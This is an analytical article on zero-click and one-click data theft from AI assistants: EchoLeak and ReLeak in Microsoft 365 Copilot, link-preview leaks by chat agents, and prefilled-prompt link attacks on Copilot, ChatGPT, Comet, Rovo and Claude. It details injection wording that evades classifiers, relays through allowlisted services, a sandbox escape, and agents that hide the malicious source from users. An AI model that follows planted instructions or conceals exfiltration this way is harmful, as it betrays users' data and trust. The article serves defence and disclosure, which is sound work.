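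## Images and files in Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak and ReLeak

Researchers have twice shown how to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot using an email that nobody had opened. The email contained instructions for the theft, which Copilot followed when the victim asked it an ordinary question about work. Unlike the people whose shared chats turned up in Google, the victim didn't have to press a button.

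Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and can read the messages and files its user can read. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) describes Copilot as a new interface to all of an organisation's data, which makes it an attractive target. Researchers at Aim Security published the first attack, EchoLeak, on 11 June 2025. Cato Networks bought Aim that September, and largely the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a sequel to EchoLeak.

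All four attacks came in by email. They went out through an image, a different image, a saved document and a piece of code.

### How a stranger's email reached the model

Only a company's employees can use its Copilot, but outsiders can send them email. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot first searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats for anything relevant to the user's question. It then gives the model the results along with the question. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation. The same search covers emails from outsiders and internal documents.

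The attacker therefore needs the search to pick the email they sent. Ravia's team did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, so they reasoned from a common design in which software turns each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. A short email on one subject would come up for only a few questions, so the researchers sent a long one with sections on many workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and put the same instructions in each. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is hard to say how many such emails a real attacker would have had to send.

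Microsoft's first defence was a classifier, a separate program that screens incoming text for prompt injections before the model reads it. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the person receiving the email. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, given how many subjects, tones and languages an injection can use.

Once the model had the email, the instructions told it to find the most sensitive information it could see and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation caused the model to use data from inside it. In ordinary computing, a program without permission to open a file can similarly get a more privileged program to open it.

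The attacker did not need to know which secrets existed, because the model selected them from its current context. That context included the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the current question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee's question about a planned merger would have made the merger documents available to the attack, while a question about the canteen menu might have exposed very little.

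### How an image carried the data out

The team first tried a link to the attacker's site with the secret in the URL. Microsoft had anticipated this, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers.

Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and pictures. Markdown allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed one of them. This let the attack work, but only if the user clicked the link.

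With an image, the user did not need to click, because the browser would load it automatically. Markdown's syntax for images is nearly the same as for links, and the filter had the same gap for both.

At this point the third defence worked. Microsoft had given Copilot's web page a content security policy with an allowlist for images, and the attacker's site was not on it. The model wrote the image's address, but the browser blocked the image from loading, so nothing leaked.

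The allowlist had about thirty entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services. The researchers searched it for a service that would pass a request on. SharePoint, which companies use for internal websites, had a function that fetched outside content to embed in a page. It would forward the secret only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The researchers then found a preview service in Teams that fetched any web address it received and required no action from the victim.

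In the finished attack, the browser requested an image from Teams. The request contained a second address, made up of the attacker's server and the secret, and Teams' servers fetched that address. The browser complied with the policy because it contacted only Teams.

A company service on an allowlist can become a relay in this way because website owners mostly use content security policies to keep hostile material out of their pages, not to stop data from leaving. Microsoft had good reason to trust Teams as a source of pictures, but a trusted source of pictures may still forward data to a stranger. Someone checking the list for this risk would have had to know, for every service on it, whether any of its functions fetches addresses on request. One entry covered every SharePoint site in the world, including those that attackers can set up themselves.

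A fourth, weaker safeguard was that Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, which might have led the employee to the strange email. But the instructions told Copilot not to mention that email. According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study of the attack, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### Was EchoLeak the first of its kind?

Aim's researchers called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. Willison (2025) considered it less novel, describing it as an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft's own Bing Chat had leaked data through images in 2023.

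Ravia's claim is narrower than it sounds. In earlier demonstrations, the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious page or document, or the attacker could take only certain kinds of data. With EchoLeak, the attacker sent the malicious text to the victim and waited for Copilot to find it. This difference matters for defense because a company can warn employees about suspicious web pages but can't realistically ask them to stop receiving email.

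### The first repair

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to the case study, Microsoft began repairs in April and completed them in May, so the flaw was fixed before the researchers published. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Less is public about what Microsoft changed. According to the case study, Copilot began to strip incoming outside content of embedded images and the kind of link that the filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly gave organisations ways to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers. These changes would have made the original email much less useful to an attacker. The case study does not cover whether Microsoft also shortened the image allowlist or stopped Teams from forwarding requests.

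One entry on the 2025 allowlist turned out to matter later. It was Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

### The three exits in ReLeak

ReLeak started the same way as EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions arrived, Copilot retrieved it while answering a routine request, and the model followed the instructions. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's prompt-injection defences stopped none of the three attacks. Cato reported them to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026.

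| Flaw | Exit channel | What contacted the attacker's server | Severity (out of 10) | Repaired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | Image in Copilot's answer | Bing's servers | Unconfirmed | 15 November |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Link in a document that Copilot had saved | Microsoft's file-processing servers | Unconfirmed | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Code run by Copilot | The code itself | 8.6 | 17 September |

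The image attack closely resembled EchoLeak but used Bing instead of Teams. Copilot put confidential data into an image address, the browser loaded the image from Bing, and Bing's servers passed the data on to the attacker. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) covered an earlier attack on Copilot, SearchLeak, in June. SearchLeak also used Bing as a relay, but it needed the user to click once, and Cato's attack did not.

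The second attack used Copilot's ability to create files. The hidden instructions had Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link whose address included the stolen data. Microsoft's servers process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background. While doing so, they contacted the address, which sent the data outside the company.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. Closing the chat did not prevent it. The employee did not have to open the document and might not have known it existed. A filter that checks only the text of Copilot's answers would not have caught the address, because it was in a file.

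The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the assistant write and run small Python programs, for instance to work out totals from a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems so that faulty or hostile code can do little damage. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave this sandbox. Cato's researchers got around the restriction, and code running in the sandbox sent the data directly to an outside server, without a browser or a relay.

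Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw as critical. Its score on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws, was first 7.4 and later 8.6. CVSS labels 8.6 "high", one step below "critical". Other flaws in Microsoft's cloud services have scored higher. *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* (三村, 2026) lists 18 flaws that Microsoft published on 17 September, the day it repaired the sandbox. Seven scored the maximum of 10, and one in Copilot scored 9.9.

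The broken promise may be more serious than the score suggests, because a company deciding whether to let Copilot run code on confidential spreadsheets would reasonably have relied on Microsoft's statement that the sandbox had no network. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) advises software developers to note that a documented block failed. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes another escape from Copilot's sandbox, which a different team had announced on 6 August. The code interpreter is also available in custom assistants that companies build with Microsoft's tools, but nobody has confirmed whether Cato's attack worked there.

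Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that helped with the work. According to Antipov, the agents wrote test cases, studied the ones that Copilot refused and adjusted their next attempts. In 2025 the Aim team had described going through the allowlist as tedious digging. If agents can now do much of that digging, attackers and defenders are both more likely to find a forgotten relay.

### Why the first repair did not last

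According to Faisal, Cato's explanation is that each ability Copilot gained became a new way for data to leave, while the model still could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. The researchers think "too little progress has been made."

This explanation fits the documents and the code better than the images. EchoLeak did not involve the documents or the code, and a repair aimed at links and images in chat would not have affected them. But Copilot was already displaying images in 2025, and Bing was already on the allowlist. It is not clear whether Bing already forwarded requests and Microsoft did not check for this, or Bing only began to do so later.

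Microsoft's repair times were tolerable for a complicated product. EchoLeak took about four months, the sandbox flaw took four to seven weeks, depending on when in the summer Cato reported it, and the Bing flaw took twelve to sixteen weeks. The main problem seems to have been that each repair came after somebody had found a way to get data out, and Copilot kept gaining new ones.

According to a table in the case study, a strict content security policy should block both the automatic loading of images and the use of a relay in an attack like EchoLeak. It would probably have stopped the Bing attack too. It could not have stopped the other two attacks, because the browser did not make those requests. Microsoft's file servers and the sandbox each needed their own limits on which addresses they could contact.

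The alternative to closing exits one by one is to guard the entry point. The case study argues that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. The same rule would have stopped all three ReLeak attacks, whatever exits Copilot had at the time.

The rule would also make Copilot less useful, because much office work involves outsiders, and a new customer's first email comes from an unknown sender. The case study proposes a softer version, in which Copilot uses outside content only when the user explicitly asks for it and does not mix it with internal material in the same answer. Copilot could then summarise a supplier's email but could not compare the supplier's quote with the department's budget, which is the kind of task many customers pay for it to do. An attacker who had broken into a trusted supplier's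 mailbox would also get around any rule based on unknown senders.

Copilot could also be allowed to read everything but be blocked from sending data out whenever it has read something from outside. It could still compare the quote with the budget, but for that answer it would show no images, save no files containing links, and run no code. Users would notice this restriction less often, though it might baffle them when they did. The case study makes a related suggestion, that Copilot ask the user for permission before contacting an outside address. It tested none of these ideas. Its table is theoretical, and it relies entirely on public information about EchoLeak.

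### No known victims, and mostly one source

There is no known case of criminals using EchoLeak or ReLeak. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published ReLeak. The only known attackers were Cato's own researchers, although some headlines suggested otherwise, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, described a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

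Microsoft's assurance is stronger than Cato's because Microsoft runs the Teams service that forwarded the data in EchoLeak and could search its own records for suspicious requests. Cato can see much less of what happens inside Microsoft's systems, so its statement that it knows of no attacks is only modest evidence that none occurred. A victim would also have had trouble spotting a successful theft, since the email stayed unread and the request went to a Microsoft address.

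Both accounts come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's product, and it says that no setting available to customers could have prevented EchoLeak. That may well be true, but it also gives customers a reason to buy additional protection. Claims that the attack was the first of its kind, or that Microsoft has made too little progress, deserve similar caution.

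There is stronger evidence that the flaws themselves are real. Microsoft spent months repairing all four, which a company would not usually do for flaws that a vendor had made up. The severity score for the sandbox flaw also went up after the first assessment.

The details of how the attacks worked are harder to check. Much of the press coverage of ReLeak adds no independent evidence. Pixel Magazine, AIAIAI.FYI and NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026) all relied on a report about Cato's findings by the news site BleepingComputer. Official records help only a little. When Cato published, two of the three catalogue entries were still marked "reserved", meaning they had numbers but no descriptions. Microsoft's advisories can also be uninformative. One from May 2026, about a different leak in the same product, is titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, so customers can't tell from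 the title which feature is affected.

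## Link previews in messaging apps

The Teams service that forwarded stolen data in EchoLeak was a preview service, and most messaging apps have something similar. When someone pastes a link to a news story into Slack or WhatsApp, a small card appears beneath it with the headline, a picture and a short summary. To make the card, a computer has to open the page before the reader decides whether to click the link.

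### Who opens the link

The computer that opens a link to create its preview may belong to the sender, the recipient or the messaging company. For Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), two researchers tested which of these popular chat apps used. With iMessage and WhatsApp, the sender's device opened the page and sent the finished preview along with the message. Slack, Discord, Instagram, Zoom and several others opened it on their own servers. In two apps, the recipient's phone opened the page as soon as the message appeared, so a stranger could learn roughly where someone was by sending them a link. The researchers reported this to both companies as a flaw.

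Their other complaints were mostly about privacy and waste. A company's server might keep a copy of a confidential document after fetching it for a preview. Instagram's servers downloaded one 2.6-gigabyte file several times, for a total of about 24.7 gigabytes, and Facebook replied that this was working as intended.

The address itself was less of a worry because people usually share links they have copied from somewhere. A site that receives a preview request therefore learns little more than that someone has mentioned one of its pages. Mysk notes that when the sender's device makes the preview, the design assumes the sender trusts the link. That assumption is normally fair when the sender is a person.

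Even a careful design from this period protects the people in the chat but not the contents of the web address. Signal's *I link therefore I am* describes previews that the sender's app fetches through a proxy, an intermediate server. This hides the sender's IP address from the site and the shared link from Signal, but the site still receives the full web address.

### Links written by an AI agent

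An AI agent, an assistant that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can write a web address that nobody has used before. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page make an employee's Slack agent reply with a link to the attacker's site, with a customer's details in the address. If link previews are on, Slack's server requests that address when the message arrives, so the attacker may have the details before anyone has read the reply. Without previews, the attacker would get them only if the employee clicked the link. A content security policy can't prevent the server's request.

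Johann Rehberger, who had reported the image leaks in Bing Chat and ChatGPT, listed previews among the dangers of chatbots in 2023. A year later, in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, he demonstrated the problem with a short program that posted a link to Slack. "Unfurling" is Slack's word for making a preview. After the program posted the link, the web server's log showed a request from Slack's preview software. Adding two settings to the program's message stopped the requests. Willison (2024), in a post of the same title, noted that Discord also fetches links and said he had not thought of this route before.

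In the same week of August 2024, PromptArmor published a related attack on Slack's own assistant, in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. Slack AI answers questions by searching the user's private channels and all of the company's public channels, including those the user has never joined. The researchers put an API key, a kind of password for programs, in a private channel. Then, playing the attacker, they created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions in it. When the user asked for the key, Slack AI found both messages and followed the instructions. It displayed an error message with a link that read "click here to reauthenticate", and the link's address contained the key.

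This theft still needed a click, but little in the answer would have discouraged one, because Slack AI cited only the user's own private channel as its source. Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that all members of a workspace are meant to be able to search public channels. That applied to the attacker's message, but the stolen key was in a private channel. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

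In May 2025 Rehberger found the preview problem in a connector Anthropic published as a reference example. The connector let an assistant post to Slack, and a company could restrict it to a single private channel. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* explains that although only members can read messages in a private channel, Slack's servers still contact the outside site when a message contains a link. In one demonstration, Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, read a source file with hidden instructions and posted a link containing a secret key from the developer's files.

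The two settings that Rehberger had published nine months earlier would have fixed the connector. Anthropic archived it two days after the report, possibly for unrelated reasons, and left it unpatched, although it was getting more than 14,000 downloads a week. *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Rehberger scored it 7.5.

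### PromptArmor's public test

By February 2026 many people were talking to agents through ordinary chat apps. One popular agent was OpenClaw, which users set up themselves and can connect to Telegram, Discord and other apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* invited the public to check whether their own combination of agent and app would leak data.

PromptArmor set up a website that logged every preview request it received, along with any data in the address. Visitors had their agents post a link to the site and then looked for the request in the log. Preview software usually includes its name, such as "Slackbot", in a request, so the log could show which app had fetched the link. It could not show which agent had written the message, so visitors "claimed" their entries and named the agent they had used. They could also report agents whose links had produced no request.

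Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click* lists the main results:

| App | Agents whose links the app fetched | Agents that visitors reported as safer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | – |
| Discord | OpenClaw, BoltBot | – |
| Slack | Cursor's Slackbot | Claude |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | – |
| Snapchat | SnapAI | – |
| WhatsApp | – | OpenClaw |
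| Signal | – | OpenClaw (running in Docker) |

Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, accounted for the largest share of the requests, but this doesn't show that it is the riskiest pair. Anyone could take part as often as they liked, so a pair with many users or one persistent tester would produce more requests than an equally leaky pair that few people tried. The test can't give a failure rate for any product.

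The right-hand column is weaker evidence than the middle one. A logged request proves that the app fetched the link, even if the agent's name comes only from the visitor. A missing request could mean that the pair is safe, that the tester had already turned previews off, or that the agent never posted the link properly. And since the testers were willing users, the results don't measure how often an attacker could trick the same agents into writing such a link.

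Slack fetched links from Cursor's bot but reportedly not from Claude, which suggests that an agent's developer can prevent the leak. OpenClaw leaked on Discord and Telegram but reportedly not on WhatsApp or Signal, the two apps in the table where Mysk had found that the sender's device makes the preview. This makes sense because when an agent writes the message, the sender is the agent's own software. If that software doesn't make previews, the message won't have one.

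PromptArmor singled out OpenClaw on Telegram because it leaked data with its default settings. Users can stop the previews by adding the line `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section of OpenClaw's settings file. According to PromptArmor, this stops the test data from reaching its site. Six months later, in August 2026, OpenClaw's official setup page, *Telegram*, still listed previews as on by default. It mentioned the setting among the formatting options, without giving a security reason to use it.

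### When the preview is the way in

Link previews can also carry an attacker's instructions into an agent. Many agents automatically open links that the user mentions and add each page's title, description and some of its text to the conversation. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how often instructions in that material could make an agent send out a secret.

The researchers, who work at eBay, ran every test on their own machines with made-up secrets. In each run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page. The agent's software fetched the page and gave its text to the model, along with the secret and a tool for making web requests. The page included an instruction, disguised as a routine connection check, to send the secret to a second server, which recorded what it received.

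Lan and colleagues put the instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the model was to send the secret in one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In the 240 runs that called for a single request, the first request contained secret data 232 times. The agent never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

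In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's written answer contained no sign of the attack, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed it.

The experiment tests more than previews. Half the runs hid the instruction in the page's body or link text, which a preview card would not normally show. This matters little, since the agent also contacted the server in 209 of the 240 runs that put it in the title or description. But the user had asked for a summary of the page, so an agent without automatic previews would still have had to read it.

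The 88% figure shouldn't be applied to commercial products. The model, qwen2.5:7b, has about seven billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they made the attack easier by putting the secret in the model's context and giving it only minimal instructions. In the 2026 public competition, attacks on leading models succeeded far less often. Lan and colleagues suggest that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they didn't test any, and the competition results offer little support for this.

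A particular attack can still succeed much more often than the competition's average. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports a high success rate against leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, in an attack on a Microsoft agent. The agent could email the user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened the message (Willison, 2026).

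The eBay experiment is more informative about defences. The researchers tested each one 30 times against the simplest version of the attack. Warning the model never to obey web pages cut the successful attacks from 30 to 20. Labelling the page's text as untrusted made no difference on its own, and combining the labels with the warning still let 17 attacks through. An allowlist stopped all 30. The model still tried to contact the attacker's server every time, but the software refused the request and would have done so whichever model sent it. This was an easy test, however, because the attacker's site was plainly not on the list. The EchoLeak attack got around a real allowlist by going through Teams.

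### Who should turn previews off

The messaging company runs the preview, but the agent's developer can often turn it off. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* explains that Slack's servers fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. By default, Slack previews links in messages from apps as well as people. Developers can change this for each message with two settings, one for ordinary pages and one for images, video and audio. They need to turn off both. If only one is off, Slack presumably still has to fetch the address to find out which setting applies, and that request leaks the data.

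Slack advises developers to "consider disabling" previews for messages from a language model. This advice is on its page about previews, which developers are most likely to read if they already know about the problem. Slack's guide *Developing an agent* does not mention previews.

PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer such settings and agent developers to use them or pass the choice on to users. It would also like apps to let people turn previews off for a whole channel. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* says PromptArmor places the responsibility largely on the messaging companies, which is stronger than what PromptArmor wrote.

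Apostol's version is probably better for the default setting, though, because a messaging company can change a default once for everybody, without thousands of developers each having to learn about the danger. Anthropic's connector left previews on for months after Rehberger's public warning, and OpenClaw kept its default after PromptArmor named it. Slack already labels agents in its interface, so it should be able to treat many of their messages differently from messages written by people.

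The developer knows more than Slack does about what a particular agent reads. A bot that only posts links to a company's own status page has no secrets to leak and reads no hostile text, and its users may like the previews. Slack also can't recognise every agent, because a developer can connect a language model through an ordinary app. Rehberger's recommendation allows for both problems: any AI software that posts to a messaging app should have previews off by default, and its developers could add an allowlist of sites for users who want previews.

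Turning off previews still leaves the link in the message. A user who clicks it sends the data to the attacker, as in the Slack AI attack.

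## Links that carry a ready-made prompt

In the Slack attacks, a link carried stolen data out of an assistant, but a link can also carry instructions into one. Many assistants accept a prompt as part of the web address that opens them, so a link on a website or in an email can start a conversation on the reader's behalf. Microsoft (2026) lists such addresses for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

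Prefilled prompt links are useful. Someone can bookmark a question they ask every morning, and a blog can offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's assistant with the request already written. People can also make an assistant their browser's default search engine. The browser then adds whatever they type to a fixed address, which is how search engines have accepted queries for decades.

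In some assistants, however, the prompt ran as soon as the page opened. Whoever wrote the link could then act with the user's authority, because the assistant was already logged in to the user's account and treated the prompt as though the user had typed it.

This gives an attacker an advantage over ordinary indirect prompt injection. A product can label the text of an email as untrusted, but a prompt from a link arrives where the user's own words go, so even a model that never confused instructions with data would follow it. Checking the link doesn't help much, because it leads to a genuine Microsoft or OpenAI address, which is what people learn to look for.

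A link that runs a search engine query does little harm, since the worst outcome is an odd page of results. Web developers also have a long-standing rule that following a link should only display something, and anything with consequences, such as a payment, should need a separate step. An assistant's prompt box looks like a search box, but a prompt can make the assistant read the user's mail and contact other websites.

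### Reprompt and the second request

Varonis, a data security company, published three attacks of this kind on Microsoft's Copilot in January, June and August 2026. *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first, which worked against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. When the victim clicked a link to Copilot's real address, Copilot immediately ran the prompt in the link.

The prompt asked Copilot to fetch a page from the attacker's server, at an address that included the victim's name. Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually refused to fetch a page without a good reason, but the researchers got around this with misleading wording. It could also remove sensitive details from the address before fetching the page, but this check covered only the first request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase on its first attempt and left it in on the second. An attacker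 could therefore bypass the check by asking for everything twice. Varonis suspects that Microsoft left later requests unchecked to keep Copilot fast.

The page that the attacker's server returned contained Copilot's next instruction. In the demonstration, the instructions were to send, in turn, the user's local time, their location, anything else Copilot knew about them and a summary of their last conversation. Copilot put each answer in the address of its next request. An attacker could base new questions on earlier answers, and anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first step.

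The theft in the Reprompt attack continued even if the victim closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). EchoLeak needed no click but had to wait for the victim to ask Copilot a suitable question, while in Reprompt the attacker wrote the question as well.

Varonis reported the Reprompt flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026). Varonis said at the time that the flaw did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

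### SearchLeak and the image that loaded too early

In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that a similar link worked against those business customers. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a page for searching a company's emails, meetings and files, and the page's address can include a search query. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. A link could therefore make Copilot find the victim's latest email and put that email's subject line in an image address.

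Email subject lines are useful to an attacker because they often contain login codes. The Next Web notes that such codes can remain valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to use one.

To block unwanted images, Microsoft's software put Copilot's answer inside a code block, which makes a browser display HTML as plain text instead of acting on it. But it did this only when the answer was complete. Like most chat products, Copilot streams its answers, displaying them while the model is still writing. The browser therefore requested the image as soon as it appeared in the partial answer, before the software turned it into harmless text.

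The browser's content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's site, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose search-by-image function fetches a picture from any address it receives. Bing therefore passed the subject line on to the attacker, as Teams had passed on stolen data in EchoLeak. ChatGPT's link check also trusted Bing's site, and Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes using Bing's redirecting links to leak data one letter at a time.

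Varonis explains that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Without the prompt in the link, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. Without the early display, the code block would have disabled the image, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked it. Fixing any one weakness would have stopped SearchLeak but left the other two for other attackers. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and fixed it on its own servers. Public accounts don't specify which of the three weaknesses it fixed.

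Reprompt's safeguard stopped too soon, after the first request, and SearchLeak's started too late. Any product that streams its answers and checks them at the end risks the second mistake. A late check can still remove an offensive sentence, which the user may not have read yet, but it can't undo an image request that has already been sent.

The simplest fix is to hold the whole answer until the check is finished, but users would then stare at an empty screen, which streaming is meant to prevent. Varonis recommends checking the output when it is displayed instead. The product could show all the model's output as plain text by default, and turn part of it into a picture or a link only after checking that part. Words would appear as quickly as before and pictures slightly later, a delay I expect few users would notice.

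### CoSnitch and the undocumented setting

The third attack again targeted Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the text in a link now only filled the prompt box, and the user had to press Enter to run it. But a second, undocumented setting in the address made the prompt run when the page loaded.

The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot. They asked why a prompt couldn't run automatically and followed up on each explanation, until Copilot named the setting in one of its refusals and described the protections that had supposedly disabled it. Chatbots are often wrong about their own workings, so the answer was weak evidence until the researchers built the link and found that it worked.

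The prompt could use any account that the victim had connected to Copilot, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. It then sent data out as it had in Reprompt, by fetching a web page whose address contained the data. Gmail's security was working properly. The user had allowed Copilot to read the mail, assuming that only they would ask it to.

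CoSnitch also included a way to plant a memory in Copilot. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, Copilot saved the attacker's text in its notes about the user, where it could influence later conversations until the user deleted it. Varonis advertises CoSnitch as "three vulnerabilities, one click", but this part did not depend on the special link.

Varonis reported CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft did not reveal how it fixed the problem, and speculates that the company told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That alone would not have been enough, because anyone who already knew the setting could have kept using it.

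### What the repairs left in place

The Next Web wrote in June that each new Copilot attack had bypassed protections the previous fix was supposed to establish. This is hard to confirm for Varonis' three attacks, because SearchLeak was in a different product from Reprompt, and Varonis reported CoSnitch a month before Microsoft finished repairing Reprompt. Microsoft may have made links wait for the user to press Enter as part of the January repair, or links without the extra setting may already have done so by December.

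Microsoft appears to have fixed individual attacks while related weaknesses stayed open. After the January patch, a link could still run a prompt on the business search page until June and on Copilot Personal until August. Bing could still relay data after the SearchLeak fix, and ReLeak used it that way later in the summer. Both Reprompt and CoSnitch used the page-fetching tool to send data out, but because the dates overlap, it is uncertain whether the January patch had restricted the tool.

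### The same flaw in other products

ChatGPT had the problem earlier. The security company Tenable gives the timeline in *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). It told OpenAI in April 2025 that ChatGPT ran prompts from links automatically. OpenAI had released a fix to everyone by the end of the month, but on 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. Browsers label requests as coming from the same website, another website or the user directly, and in July OpenAI added a restriction based on that label. This presumably lets a user's own bookmark run a prompt but stops a link on a stranger's page from doing so.

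Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, was also vulnerable. LayerX, a browser security company, built links that made Comet copy a user's emails and calendar invitations and send them to an outside server. When LayerX reported this in August 2025, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact (also reported by The Hacker News, 2025). According to a second-hand account from Valasys Media, Perplexity later confirmed that it had found the issue independently and patched it.

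Atlassian, a workplace software company, had the flaw in its assistant Rovo. A link could place a prompt in Rovo's chat without a warning or a request for confirmation, and Rovo's built-in research agent could then send company data to the public web. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that if the attacker left the victim's company out of the link, Atlassian filled in the user's default organisation, so one link could work on employees of many companies. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

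Anthropic's Claude website already had the obvious protection, which was to put a link's prompt in the message box and wait for the user to press Enter. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* reports that Claude Desktop, the company's app for computers, accepted similar links but sent the prompt immediately. The app displayed the prompt afterwards, but it folded long messages to show only the opening lines. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.1.2321 by making the app wait, as the website did.

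### Waiting for the user to press send

Waiting for the user to submit the prompt adds one keypress for most users. It is more annoying for people who use an assistant as their browser's search engine, because they have to press Enter once in the address bar and again in the assistant. OpenAI's approach should spare them the second keypress, though its first attempt at a fix suggests this approach is harder to get right than waiting.

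The remedy would have worked better in some of these cases than in others:

| Case | What happened after the click | Would waiting have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | The prompt ran | Probably |
| SearchLeak | The prompt ran as a search | Probably |
| CoSnitch, stolen email | The prompt ran because of the extra setting | Only if no setting could turn waiting off |
| CoSnitch, planted memory | No special link needed | No |
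| Claude Desktop | The prompt ran | Probably; this was Anthropic's fix |
| Claude website | The prompt filled the box | No |

People may not read a prompt before sending it, and those who do may not notice an attack. Reprompt's prompt mixed made-up code with a question about a bird, which might have put many people off. But Tenable points out that a link's prompt can simply ask for a summary of a web page that contains the malicious instructions. A user who read that request would have little reason to be suspicious.

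Reading a ready-made prompt carefully before sending it may not be enough to protect the user. Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, found that a link to the Claude website could include text that did not appear in the prompt box but went to the model when the user pressed Enter. The visible part might be a harmless request to summarise the news. In the full demonstration, the hidden part had Claude look through the user's past conversations and upload one to an attacker's account. The complete prompt appeared in the conversation only after it was sent, when the data could already have been uploaded. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

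Luz also found a way to get people to click without sending them anything. A redirect on Anthropic's site would forward visitors to any address. Google Ads checks that an advert's displayed site matches the site it links to, and an advert that displayed Anthropic's site and linked to the redirect would pass. An attacker could therefore buy an advert that looked like the normal search result for Claude but led to the prepared prompt. Someone who arrived that way wanted to use Claude and might well have pressed Enter. Anthropic has since closed this route too, according to Oasis Security.

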